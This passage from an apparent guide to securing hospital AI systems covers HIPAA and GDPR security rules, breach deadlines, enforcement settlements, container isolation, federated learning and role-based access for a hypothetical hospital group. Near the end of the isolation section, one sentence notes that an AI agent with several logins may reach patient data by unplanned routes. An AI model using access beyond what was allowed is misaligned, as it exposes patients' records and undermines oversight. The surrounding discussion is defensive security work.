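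Encryption is addressable both for stored data and for data in transit. Suppose the Ohio hospital has an old blood-gas analyser that sends lactate results to the record system and cannot encrypt them. Replacing it might be unreasonable this year. The hospital could record its decision to keep the analyser, put it on its own network segment, and set a replacement date. An unencrypted training table would be much harder to defend, because ordinary database software can encrypt it cheaply.

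Hospitals also have reason to encrypt because HIPAA's breach-notice duty covers only *unsecured* PHI, meaning PHI that unauthorised people could read. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards* explains that intercepted data need no notice if they were encrypted, whereas a breach of access controls alone does require one. Encryption helps when someone loses a laptop, but much less when an intruder signs in with a doctor's password, because the system decrypts the records for anyone signed in as the doctor.

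### Security under the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR applies to processors as well as controllers, so it binds the language-model vendor directly. As Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification* reproduces it, the article requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk". It gives four examples of suitable measures:

- pseudonymisation and encryption;
- keeping systems confidential, accurate, available and resilient;
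- being able to restore data promptly after an incident;
- regularly testing whether the measures work.

The words "as appropriate" qualify the GDPR's whole list of security measures, so encryption is not always mandatory in Ireland either. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's procedure for addressable measures, but the Irish hospital must be able to demonstrate its compliance, which in practice means recording the same kind of reasoning.

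Article 25, on *data protection by design and by default*, requires the controller to build in safeguards when it decides how to process the data, as well as during the processing. For example, it might choose the sepsis model's fields before anyone writes the extraction job. By default, the system must process only the data each purpose needs, store them only as long as that purpose requires, and limit who can see them. A new data scientist's account should therefore have no access to patient records until someone grants it.

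Article 25 binds controllers but not the companies that make their software. If the vendor's product keeps prompts for 30 days unless the customer changes a setting, the Irish hospital has to find that setting and decide whether it needs the 30 days.

Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The article lists large-scale processing of health data as an example, so the Irish hospital needs one assessment for the sepsis model and another for the summaries, unless a single assessment can properly cover both. In each assessment, the hospital must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and set out measures to address them. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, ask patients or their representatives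 for their views. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the regulator before processing starts.

A GDPR impact assessment covers more than a HIPAA risk analysis. For example, a sepsis model could be secure but miss more cases in one ethnic group than in others. A risk analysis might not cover this problem, but an impact assessment should, because the missed cases are a risk to patients. Larkfield can use one map of its data flows for both documents, but the Ohio risk analysis cannot replace the Irish impact assessment.

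### Controls, clauses and evidence

The table matches the usual controls to the legal text. HIPAA references are to Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Neither law lists the evidence in the fourth column, but an inspector could reasonably ask for it.

| Control | HIPAA clause | GDPR article | Evidence | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B), 164.312(a)(1) | 25(1), 32(1)(b) | Network map, firewall rules, results of a test connection | Misuse by people and programs inside the boundary |
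| Separate roles | 164.308(a)(3)–(4), 164.312(a)(1) | 25(2), 32(4) | List of roles, approvals, latest review of access | Misuse by someone whose role allows access |
| Authentication | 164.312(a)(2)(i), 164.312(d) | 32(1)(b) | Sign-in settings, list of accounts and their owners | Anything a user does after signing in |
| Encryption | 164.312(a)(2)(iv), 164.312(e)(2)(ii) | 32(1)(a) | Settings, list of key holders, reasons for exceptions | Anyone with the key or a working login |
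| Audit trail | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), 164.312(b) | 5(2), 32(1) | Sample entries, signed records of reviews | Misuse that no one looks for; patient data in the log itself |
| Deletion | 164.310(d)(2)(i)–(ii) | 5(1)(e), 17 | Retention schedule, deletion records, expiry dates of backups | Data that a trained model has memorised |
| Vendor contract | 164.308(b), 164.314(a), 164.504(e) | 28 | Signed contract, list of subcontractors | What the vendor actually does |

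HIPAA has no general clause on isolation. A required measure in the Security Rule, 164.308(a)(4)(ii)(A), has "isolating" in its title, but it applies only to a clearinghouse that belongs to a larger organisation. Larkfield would therefore have to justify isolating its sepsis server as a response to its own risk analysis and as a way to control access.

HIPAA and the GDPR differ more on deletion than the table suggests. HIPAA regulates how a hospital disposes of ePHI but sets no deadline for doing so. The GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires, and in some circumstances lets a patient demand erasure. The Ohio hospital could therefore keep an old training export securely for years without breaking the Security Rule, while the Irish hospital would have to justify each extra year it kept one.

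### The amendments proposed in January 2025

HHS last revised the Security Rule in 2013. In January 2025 it proposed a much stricter version, in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make nearly all of them compulsory, with limited exceptions. Its main technical demands are:

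- encryption of ePHI, both stored and in transit;
- multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone;
- network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest;
- a written inventory of technology assets and a map of how ePHI moves through them, both updated at least once a year.

The proposal also contains HHS's clearest account of how the Security Rule applies to AI. HHS explains that HIPAA protects ePHI in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a covered entity or business associate maintains for its covered functions (90 Fed. Reg. at 989–991). HHS was describing the rules already in force, so its explanation matters even if the amendments never take effect. A court would not have to follow it, however.

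HHS expects an organisation's risk analysis to consider the type and amount of ePHI an AI tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. At Larkfield's Ohio hospital, the summarising model needs a longer analysis than the sepsis model because it reads whole notes and sends them outside. Under the proposal, the asset inventory would list both tools and any other AI software that Larkfield trained on ePHI.

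One footnote to the AI passage cites section 164.508 for the duty to repeat a risk analysis, but that section is about patients' authorisations. The relevant duties are in sections 164.306 and 164.308. Another footnote states that an organisation keeping ePHI for research is not performing a covered function. A research team would be unwise to conclude from this that its copies need no protection, because section 164.302 applies the Security Rule to a covered entity's ePHI without any exception for research.

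HHS estimated that the amendments would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. In February 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology chiefs, joined other health-care groups in asking the government to withdraw the proposal. They objected to the cost and the short deadlines, and argued that the proposal conflicted with a 2021 law that requires HHS to consider an organisation's existing security practices when it sets penalties.

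The cost objection is stronger for some measures than for others. A small rural hospital may struggle to redesign a network full of old medical devices. Multi-factor sign-in for staff is far cheaper, and a hospital without it would already have trouble arguing that its security is reasonable.

HHS has since moved the planned date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most.

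HHS's web page *The Security Rule*, last reviewed in March 2026, still lists the proposal as a proposed rule, but some other web pages wrongly describe it as a final rule that hospitals must already follow. This mistake has been easier to make since November 2026, when HHS published a final rule amending the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Larkfield can sensibly prepare for the proposed security measures, but it should check any vendor's claim that "the new HIPAA rule" requires a product.

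### Deadlines for breach notices

HIPAA requires a covered entity to notify affected patients of a breach of unsecured PHI without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the entity must notify HHS at the same time. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the entity must also notify prominent media outlets. The entity must log breaches that affect fewer than 500 people and report them to HHS within 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

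The 60 days begin when the hospital knows about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so failing to read the logs does not delay the start. The law treats the hospital as knowing once any employee other than the culprit knows.

Article 33 of the GDPR currently requires the controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Article 34 requires the controller to tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A processor must tell the controller of a breach without undue delay.

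Suppose the vendor discovers at noon on 1 March that an intruder has read prompts from both Larkfield hospitals, and tells them at noon on 3 March. The Irish hospital would normally have until noon on 6 March to notify the Irish regulator. The Ohio hospital would have until 2 May at the latest to notify its patients. If the vendor is legally the Ohio hospital's agent, the hospital is treated as knowing what the vendor knew on 1 March, so the latest date becomes 30 April.

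HIPAA also gives the vendor up to 60 days to tell the Ohio hospital. If the vendor is not an agent and both companies take the full 60 days, patients could wait 120 days, so Larkfield should put a much shorter deadline in the contract.

### Penalties for missing risk analyses

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA and has made risk analysis a priority. It usually reviews the analysis after a breach. HHS announced four settlements on 23 April 2026, all following ransomware attacks, in which criminals block access to data until the victim pays. Two more settlements followed in June and July. In the five cases below for which HHS gives exact numbers, the settlement payments had little relation to the number of people affected.

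| Organisation | People affected | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Axia Women's Health | 37,989 | $320,000 |
| Assured Imaging | 244,813 | $375,000 |
| Consociate Health | 136,539 | $225,000 |
| Star Group's health plan | 9,316 | $245,000 |
| Spencer Gifts' health plan | More than 10,000 | $450,000 |
| OSF Healthcare | 53,907 | $552,250 |

The figure for Spencer Gifts comes from Montague (2026), in *Health plan settlement marks OCR’s 20th ransomware enforcement action*.

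Star Group's plan paid about $26 for each person affected, and Assured Imaging about $1.50. MMG, a business associate whose breach exposed the data of about 15 million people, paid only $10,000, apparently because of its finances, according to JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. Hospitals that use a small vendor can't rely on the threat of a large penalty to keep it careful.

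Enforcement is also slow. OSF discovered the ransomware attack in April 2021 and settled in July 2026. HHS faulted it for notifying patients and the department late, as well as for the missing risk analysis. OSF agreed to two years of monitoring, as did the four organisations that settled in April.

Lehigh Valley Health Network, in Pennsylvania, agreed in October 2026 to pay $800,000 over a 2023 attack in which criminals published sensitive photographs of patients. HHS found, among other failures, that the network lacked a risk analysis, did not regularly review system activity and sent notices late. The network had already settled a class action by patients for $65 million, about 80 times as much (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*). Lawsuits may give a large hospital a stronger financial reason to analyse its risks than the regulator does.

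European regulators can fine organisations for poor security too. Breaches of GDPR Articles 25, 32 and 35 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Centric Health, a chain of medical practices, €460,000 after a ransomware attack that affected about 70,000 patients.

None of the American settlements was about an AI system, but the Lehigh Valley attack has a parallel in clinical machine learning. Lehigh Valley Health Network detected the intrusion in the computer system of a physician group it had acquired. A hospital can easily leave such a system out of its risk analysis, and it can just as easily leave out a search index or monitoring table that an engineering team set up for itself.

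## Containers and network isolation

Each Larkfield hospital runs the sepsis model in a container on its own server. The container limits what the model's program can reach on that server, and firewall rules limit which other machines it can contact. Both limits matter because the program handles test results from every inpatient, and much of its code comes from free software libraries that nobody at Larkfield has read.

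### What a container separates and what it shares

A container starts from an *image*, a package of files with the program and the libraries it needs. When the server starts the container, its operating system can restrict the program in four ways:

- The program has its own set of files, which come from the image. It cannot open the server's other folders unless someone *mounts* one, which means making it available inside the container.
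- It cannot list or interfere with programs running outside the container.
- It has its own network address, and an administrator can choose which machines it may contact. Docker, the best-known container software, allows connections to the internet unless someone turns them off.
- It can use only a set amount of memory and processor time, if the administrator sets a cap. A faulty model then cannot slow down everything else on the server.

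All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or send a message, the sepsis program makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kernel also enforces the container's limits, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program *escape* and reach the server's files and other containers. If the same server ran a billing tool, an escape could expose the billing records too.

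Large models often run on a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once. Containers that use one also depend on its driver, the software the operating system uses to control the device. Several containers may share a driver, and part of it runs with kernel privileges.

A *virtual machine* is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several simulated computers, each with a complete operating system. An intruder who takes over one machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the others. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers. A hospital can run containers inside virtual machines so that programs handling patient data don't share a kernel with unrelated programs. Neither containers nor virtual machines stop the physical server's administrators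 from reading the data, which hardware-protected computing tries to prevent.

The main official guide to container security is the US standards institute's *Application Container Security Guide*, SP 800-190 (NIST, 2017). An official summary, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), lists six things to protect: the image, the registry that stores images, the orchestrator that starts and manages containers, the container itself, the host's operating system and the hardware. Two US security agencies later wrote a guide to Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator. *Updated: Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (CISA, 2022) announced a revised edition that incorporated comments from security specialists.

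### Configuring the sepsis container

Larkfield writes the container's settings in a configuration file. An inspector may ask why each setting is there, so the team should record what harm it prevents and which legal duty it helps meet.

The image contains no patient data. If an engineer included 500 real admissions to test each new version, everyone who can download the image could read them. Deleting the records later might not remove them, because images consist of layers and a file deleted in one layer can remain readable in the layer beneath. Invented patients are enough for this test. Keeping real records out of the image supports HIPAA's access-control standard. It also supports the GDPR's limit on storage, because the Irish hospital could never be sure of deleting every copy of an image. The trained model needs a separate check, since it may have memorised some of its training records.

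The container's file system is read-only, so the program can't leave rows of patient values on disk, and an intruder can't install tools or alter the model. If the program needs working space, the team gives it a small area of memory that empties when the container stops. A read-only file system helps meet the duty of integrity in both laws (section 164.312(c)(1) of the Security Rule and Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR). It adds little work because staff normally update a container by replacing it and keep its data elsewhere, as Chandramouli and colleagues explain.

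The program runs under an ordinary user account and may make only the system calls on an approved list. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend such a list for each container, along with a ban on high-risk calls such as those that restart the host. These limits are meant to keep the program from escaping its container, a known risk that must by law be reduced to a reasonable level.

Patient data can enter the container only through a *data loader*, which at Larkfield is the extraction program. The loader sends the container only the approved fields, under a random request number, and matches the returned score to the patient. The model server has no login to the record system, so an intruder who took it over could read the rows passing through but could not look up a particular person's HIV result. The loader helps meet HIPAA's minimum necessary rule and the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

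The container cannot connect to the internet. Otherwise a malicious library could send every row to an attacker, and even a legitimate one might send its developer an error report containing patient values. *Clinical MLOps* (2026), a proposed framework for running hospital AI, also recommends strict controls on outgoing connections. Its demonstration used a public, de-identified database, so it gives little evidence of how these controls work on a busy hospital network. Blocking outgoing connections helps meet the duty of confidentiality in both laws and stops the Irish server from accidentally sending data outside the EU. It is less convenient for engineers, who must bring in every update through the hospital's own registry.

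The container receives its secrets (passwords and keys) only when it starts. One of these is the key that protects its connection to the loader. If an engineer wrote that key into the image, anyone with a copy could pose as the loader, and changing the key would require rebuilding the image. A separate secrets service can supply the key at start-up and replace it on a schedule. This helps meet HIPAA's authentication standard and Article 32 of the GDPR.

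The server runs only images that the security team has digitally signed after they passed their tests, and it checks the signature before starting the container. An intruder without the signing key can't substitute a program that scores every patient as low-risk, and an engineer can't put an untested version on the ward by mistake. Signing, too, serves the duty of integrity. A signature shows who approved an image and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed image can still contain flaws.

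Development takes place on a separate network. *Towards a trustworthy, secure and reliable enclave for machine learning* (2022) describes the usual research environment in hospitals as a researcher's desktop, which typically has the fewest restrictions and is rarely audited. If such a desktop could reach the ward's model server, so could any malware on it. At Larkfield, finished images pass from development to production only through the registry. This arrangement supports HIPAA's standard on managing access to ePHI and the GDPR's duty of security, and it would partly provide the network segmentation that HHS has proposed. The development network still needs strong protection because the team trains models there on data from real admissions.

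### Containers in German emergency departments

The German network AKTIN shows how hospitals handle requests from outside researchers to run code on their records. *Implementation report on pioneering federated data access* (Bienzeisler, Kombeiz and colleagues, 2025) studies the network's logs from 2017 to 2024. By 2024, AKTIN connected 58 emergency departments and gave access to more than 7.9 million records.

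Each department keeps its records in a local database. A central committee reviews research proposals, and AKTIN's technicians turn the approved ones into queries. The department's server regularly checks a central server for new queries. Because the hospital's side starts the connection, the hospital doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections. Local staff see the code and a letter explaining its purpose, then decide whether to run it. They can also inspect the results before sending them.

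Departments completed 87% of about 76,000 queries, rejected 1% and left most of the rest unanswered. About 95% of the queries were periodic, such as daily reports on respiratory illness, and these can run automatically once a department has approved the first, so the overall completion rate may overstate how readily departments cooperated. Departments completed 80% of the individual queries, typically in four days, though some took months.

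Bienzeisler and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Hospitals approve the network's IT security in different ways, with no standard procedure. Inspecting results creates a spreadsheet file that staff can easily share. The system doesn't automatically check whether a query is safe, so the hospitals have to trust that nobody will send a malicious one. Data-protection officers short of time may leave the decision to clinicians, who can judge whether the letter describes a worthwhile study, but few clinicians could tell whether the code matches the letter. Bienzeisler and colleagues suggest independent code reviews or a rule that two people must approve each query.

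A related project, KlimaNot, builds models from AKTIN's records and weather data. *A Secure Architecture for Deploying Machine Learning Models in Distributed Healthcare Settings* (Hüning, Kombeiz and colleagues, 2025) proposes running these models in containers inside each hospital. Local IT and medical staff would approve each model before it ran. The model would receive data only through a dedicated loader and would never access the raw records.

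An analysis of real hospitals found several difficulties in deploying models. Hospitals have different equipment, so one fixed set-up will not suit them all. Each hospital's own IT and clinical staff must approve a model, so 58 departments could require dozens of separate approvals. Hospitals also need registries and version control, or they will lose track of which model is running where.

The design is still a proposal that the KlimaNot project is evaluating, and Hüning and colleagues give no results from attempts to break it. The design depends heavily on the loader. If the loader passed on whole charts, the model would have the database's contents despite being isolated from it, so Larkfield's staff should review changes to the loader at least as carefully as changes to the model.

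### UCSF's imaging system

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) combined containers with virtual machines in an earlier system for medical scans. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to test three models on patients' scans as they came in. One model outlined brain tumours, one measured livers before transplants and one looked for hip fractures.

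Scanners sent their images to a router, which forwarded copies to a model according to fixed rules. For example, the hip model automatically received only pelvis X-rays from chosen machines. Clinicians could also send a scan to a model manually.

The containers ran inside two virtual machines, one for testing and one for live use, each with its own graphics processor. Both were behind the clinical firewalls. The test machine needed this protection too because engineers tried out the models on real scans. During the studies, Hawkins and colleagues kept the results outside the clinical record, in a separate database that clinicians could open from their usual image viewer.

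Each model ran as a chain of containers. One container might select the right image and the next might run the model, and they passed files through shared folders. This made the parts easy to reuse for other models, but it did little to protect privacy within the chain, since successive containers handled the patient's data.

The hip model processed 200 exams in 13 weeks, taking about 20 seconds for each. The brain-tumour model averaged 2.9 minutes, compared with the ten minutes radiologists had asked for, and UCSF later adopted it for routine use. Several layers of isolation were therefore compatible with clinical work. The study measured speed and reliability but did not test whether an intruder could get through the layers.

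A hospital that copied this design today would have to replace the operating system and the deployment software. The servers ran Ubuntu 18.04, whose standard free support ended in May 2023, three months before the study appeared in a journal. NVIDIA, which made the deployment software, was already moving it into another project.

### Sending the model to the data

Larkfield could avoid sending Irish records to Ohio by training the model in both places. *Federated learning* does this in rounds. A coordinator sends the same model to each hospital, which trains it briefly on its own patients' records. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and each hospital sends the changed values back as an *update*. The coordinator averages the updates and sends out the new model for the next round.

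The usual method gives more influence to hospitals with more patients. If hospital *k* trains on *n*ₖ admissions and returns the weight *w*ₖ, the new weight is

*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Suppose the Ohio site trains on 30,000 admissions and returns 0.8 for one weight, while the Ireland site trains on 10,000 and returns 0.4. The new weight is (30,000 × 0.8 + 10,000 × 0.4) / 40,000 = 0.7. In a real model, the same calculation applies to every weight.

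No patient record leaves either hospital, but the coordinator receives each hospital's update and the number of admissions used to compute it. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, warn that someone who can inspect unprotected updates can sometimes reconstruct training records from them. Their paper is a literature review with no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how easy this would be with a sepsis model.

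Gorkhali and Shrestha consider *secure aggregation* the most practical basic protection when the participants are institutions such as hospitals. It lets the coordinator see the combined update without seeing any single hospital's contribution. This would not help Larkfield, because it has only two hospitals. The Ohio team knows its own weight was 0.8 and the average was 0.7, so it can work out that Ireland's was 0.4. Moving the coordinator to Ireland would not help either, because Ohio has to receive the averaged model to use it.

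Larkfield could recruit more hospitals or use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single patient. The noise can make a sepsis model less accurate, though, so the model may miss patients who need treatment. For two hospitals, training separate models may be better.

The coordinator also needs to know how well the model works at each hospital. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend separate reports because a good overall average can hide poor results at a rural hospital or among elderly patients. But detailed reports can also reveal patient data. If only one patient under 20 had sepsis at the Irish hospital last month, a report on sepsis cases in that age group would describe only that patient.

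Federated learning is therefore not automatically anonymous in law. If the Ohio team had means reasonably likely to let it identify patients from Irish updates, the updates would be personal data, and sending them to Ohio would be a transfer out of the EU. Containers don't change this, because the update leaves through a connection that the hospital has deliberately opened. They do give every hospital the same training software, which makes faults easier to trace.

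### Where isolation fails

Much of a container's protection depends on its settings, which an administrator can change in a minute. A Larkfield engineer investigating a fault might open the internet connection to download a diagnostic tool and forget to close it. The model would still work normally, so nobody would notice. Staff find out much sooner when a firewall blocks too much, because something stops working. In AKTIN, firewall problems were one of the two main causes of failed queries.

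Larkfield should therefore test the limits from inside the container by trying to reach an outside website, the record system and the development network. All three attempts should fail. If a program runs this test every night, the engineer's mistake will last for hours instead of months.

Orchestrators such as Kubernetes add many more settings that can be misconfigured. The US Air Force's 960th Cyberspace Wing notes in *NSA, CISA release Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* that attackers who target Kubernetes have traditionally sought mainly data. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA and CISA Jointly Provide Guidance on Kubernetes Security*, the NSA and CISA advise administrators to separate networks, scan containers for known flaws and periodically review Kubernetes settings.

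A hospital with one or two models may not need an orchestrator such as Kubernetes. AI Sweden's *MLOps on prem without Kubernetes* (2025) describes a simpler system that the organisation is developing with Region Halland, a Swedish regional authority that runs hospitals. It starts with Docker, version control and basic automation, and leaves room to move to Kubernetes later. The project mainly aims to get models into use faster, but a smaller system is also easier to check.

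Shared graphics software is another weak point. In 2024 and 2025 NVIDIA published fixes for serious flaws in the software that connects containers to its graphics processors, which could have let a program escape from its container. Hospitals that use this software need to install such fixes quickly, and they can limit the damage from the next flaw by giving sensitive models their own virtual machine. Larkfield can simply leave the graphics software out, because its sepsis model reads a couple of dozen values per patient and can run on an ordinary processor.

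Images also become less safe with age, because someone may find a flaw in a library after the image containing it has passed every scan. Larkfield should keep scanning the images it already runs and rebuild them when fixes appear. Chandramouli and colleagues point out that, with containers, this work moves largely from the operations team to the developers. At Larkfield the developers are data scientists, who may not realise that security updates are now their job.

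Leaks are hardest to prevent when they use connections the container needs. The sepsis container has to return a score, and a tampered model could hide patient values in a score with fifteen decimal places. The loader can prevent most of this by accepting only whole numbers from 0 to 100. Logs are a bigger problem because they contain free text and many people can read them. Larkfield can restrict the container's log to fixed fields, such as the time, the model version and an error code.

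Isolation protects patient data much less when the language model summarises notes, because Larkfield has to send whole notes to the vendor. A firewall must let the notes out for the summaries to work. It can make sure they go to the right company, but it can't control what the company does with them.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps and carries them out with other software. An agent that can sign in to several systems may reach patient data by a route nobody planned. A hospital that uses agents should therefore limit which systems they can reach, even if it has already isolated its patient data.

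### What a container proves to a regulator

Evidence of isolation is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose Larkfield learns that a library in its sepsis image has contained malicious code for three weeks. The team can produce the signed image, the configuration file, the firewall's records and the results of 21 nightly tests. The configuration file shows only what the team intended, so the firewall records and test results matter more. If they show that the container made no outside connections, the Ohio hospital has a good argument that there is a low probability the PHI was compromised, and may not have to notify thousands of patients. The Irish hospital could use the same evidence to argue that the incident is unlikely to put people at risk.

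The same evidence would not help much if the regulator asked why Larkfield was scoring these patients, or whether the model needed all its fields. It also would not show who had read the extract table or the scores, because both are outside the container. Larkfield would need to show which people and programs had access to them and how they used that access.

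## Separate roles, access rights and audit trails

Isolation keeps outsiders away from Larkfield's patient data, but many employees and several programs still need access. Access rights determine what each of them may open. An *audit trail* records who or what accessed which data, when and through which system, so the hospital can check how they used those rights. Authorities in Europe and the United States have found hospitals at fault over both access rights and audit trails. None of the five cases below involved malware or a broken firewall.

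### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Suppose the Ohio hospital has 2,000 staff, and its record system has 50 separate permissions, such as reading blood results or signing prescriptions. Setting each permission for each person would take 100,000 decisions. Under *role-based access control*, the hospital gives permissions to job roles and gives people the roles they need. With 20 roles, it would make 1,000 decisions about permissions, plus one role assignment for each employee. A new nurse who is given the nursing role has the right access on her first morning.

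A role describes the kind of work someone does, but not which patients they do it for. *Attribute-based access control* adds conditions about the user, the record and the situation. A rule might allow a request only if the user is a nurse, the patient is on a ward where the nurse is working today, and nobody has marked the record as restricted. Such rules depend on accurate, current data. If a patient changes wards at 3 a.m. and the clerk updates the system at 7, nurses on the new ward cannot open the patient's chart for four hours. Most hospitals would do best to use roles to decide which types of data someone can see, and attributes to decide which patients' data they can see.

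Both methods serve the principle of *least privilege*, which is that every user and program should have only the access its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975, and it is the engineering counterpart of HIPAA's minimum necessary rule.

Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, paid $240,000 in 2023 after security guards looked through the records of 419 people, according to HHS. Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* reports that 23 guards in the emergency department had used their own logins. Stronger sign-in would not have helped, because those logins were valid. A guard may need to know which room a patient is in, but a list of names and rooms is enough for that, without access to charts. IAPP's *OCR issues $240K fine over records snooping* (2023) quotes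 the head of HHS's enforcement office calling such access "a recurring issue across the healthcare industry".

Separate roles also fail to protect data when nobody maintains them. In 2018 Portugal's data-protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital €400,000. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* reports that the hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but only 296 doctors, and that any doctor could open any patient's file regardless of specialty. At least nine social workers could also open clinical data, according to the German site datenschutz notizen. Garrigues' *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* attributes €300,000 of the fine to indiscriminate access and €100,000 to a lack of organisational measures.

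The Portuguese regulator had not published its decision when Inside Privacy wrote about the case, so these details come from the press and from lawyers, who disagree even on whether the fine dates from July or October. The hospital contested the fine. IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations* reports that it argued, among other things, that the government had not yet formally appointed the regulator under the GDPR. The hospital also pointed to its use of an outside data-processing service, but according to Sharma's *GDPR Case Study*, the regulator held the hospital responsible. Larkfield should expect the same answer if it blames the supplier of its record system for badly designed roles.

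A hospital that never closes the accounts of temporary doctors can accumulate hundreds of surplus accounts, and someone may keep using one. Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in Florida, paid $5.5 million over a breach that affected 115,143 people. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) reports that someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, which exposed the data of 80,000 people. Faegre Drinker's *Costly failure to safeguard protected health information from unauthorized staff* mentions improper access by 12 users at affiliated offices.

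Memorial had rules on who could have access, but no procedure for reviewing and ending it. In several risk analyses between 2007 and 2012, it had also identified the risk of not reviewing its logs, but it did not act. The account belonged to someone who had worked for another organisation, and a hospital's personnel office seldom hears when such a person leaves. Larkfield has the same problem with the vendor's support engineers. It can give outside accounts an expiry date, perhaps 90 days ahead, so that access ends unless someone renews it.

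### Larkfield's roles

The table shows how Larkfield might divide access to its sepsis system. The training data are *pseudonymised*, meaning a code replaces each patient's identifiers and a separate key links the codes back to names.

| Role | Raw records | Training data | Re-identification key | Model weights | Scores | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Patients in her care | None | None | None | Patients in her care | None |
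| Data engineer | Temporary access, to repair a failed extract | Read, except during a repair | None | None | None | Errors from the extracts |
| Model developer | None | Read | None | Create and test | Pseudonymised copies | Test system only |
| System operator | None | None | None | Install signed versions | None | Read technical logs |
| Key custodian | None | None | Use, on an approved request | None | None | None |
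| Auditor | Single records, during an investigation | None | None | None | Single scores, during an investigation | Read everything, change nothing |
| Loader's service account | Approved fields, current inpatients | None | None | None | Write | Add entries |

The service account belongs to the loader because the model server has no login to the record system. The data engineer's access changes during repairs because she could otherwise open both tables and undo the pseudonyms without the key, by matching a patient's age and unusual set of blood results. Larkfield can make repairs rare by having a scheduled program run the extracts and letting engineers test their code on invented patient records.

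The key custodian should work outside the data-science team. If a model developer notices a training record that suggests a missed cancer, she can send the record's code to the custodian, who looks up the name and tells the patient's doctor. The patient gets help without the developer learning who the patient is.

*Separation of duties* means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. At Larkfield, no person should hold both halves of any of these pairs:

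- The training data and the re-identification key. Together they are simply a named patient file.
- Access to patient data and the power to alter the log. Anyone with both could read a neighbour's chart and remove the evidence.
- Asking for access and approving it. This includes using an emergency override and later judging whether it was justified.
- Building a model and approving its release. A developer with a deadline is a poor judge of whether her own tests were thorough.

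Larkfield has to check these pairs for each person rather than each account. In teaching hospitals, some doctors also develop models and may have a separate account for each job. Each account is within the rules, but the doctor can still recognise her own patients in the training data. People who change jobs inside a hospital also tend to keep their old permissions when they get new ones.

A small team cannot assign a different person to each of the seven roles. The data engineer can also serve as the system operator without creating a forbidden pair of roles, provided the logs go to a machine she does not administer. Operators must still be monitored, because someone who manages a system can often give herself a role in it. Larkfield can require a second person to approve each change of permissions and notify the auditor of the change.

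### A request in an emergency

A patient with pneumonia collapses on a ward in Ohio at 2.40 a.m. An intensive-care doctor who has never met her runs to her and needs her medical history.

The doctor signs in with her staff card and a PIN. Requiring two kinds of proof makes a stolen password useless on its own. In its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000, partly because staff could sign in with just a username and password instead of a card and PIN. Staff who had used a card could then sign in at any workstation for four hours by tapping it again.

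Quick sign-in matters on a ward because staff who lose a minute at every computer start using whichever account is already open, and the log then records their actions under the wrong name. Mondaq's *Just what the Data Protection Commission ordered* lists a ban on using colleagues' accounts among its measures for Irish hospitals.

The record system has now identified the doctor, and her role allows her to read charts. It then applies the attribute rule and denies access because the patient isn't on her ward. Refusal could kill the patient, so HIPAA requires a procedure for getting necessary data in an emergency. Hospitals usually build an override, often called "break the glass". At Haga, the employee saw a message that she had no authority to open the record and a prompt to explain why she needed it. At Larkfield, the doctor selects "cardiac arrest", and the chart opens. The override covers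 only this patient and ends after twelve hours.

The system logs the doctor's identity, the patient, the time, the workstation and the reason. The next morning a privacy officer, who has the auditor's role in the table, compares the entry with the hospital's list of emergency calls. The list shows a call for a cardiac arrest on that ward at 2.41, so the officer closes the case within a minute. If there were no such call, the officer would ask the doctor and her manager to explain.

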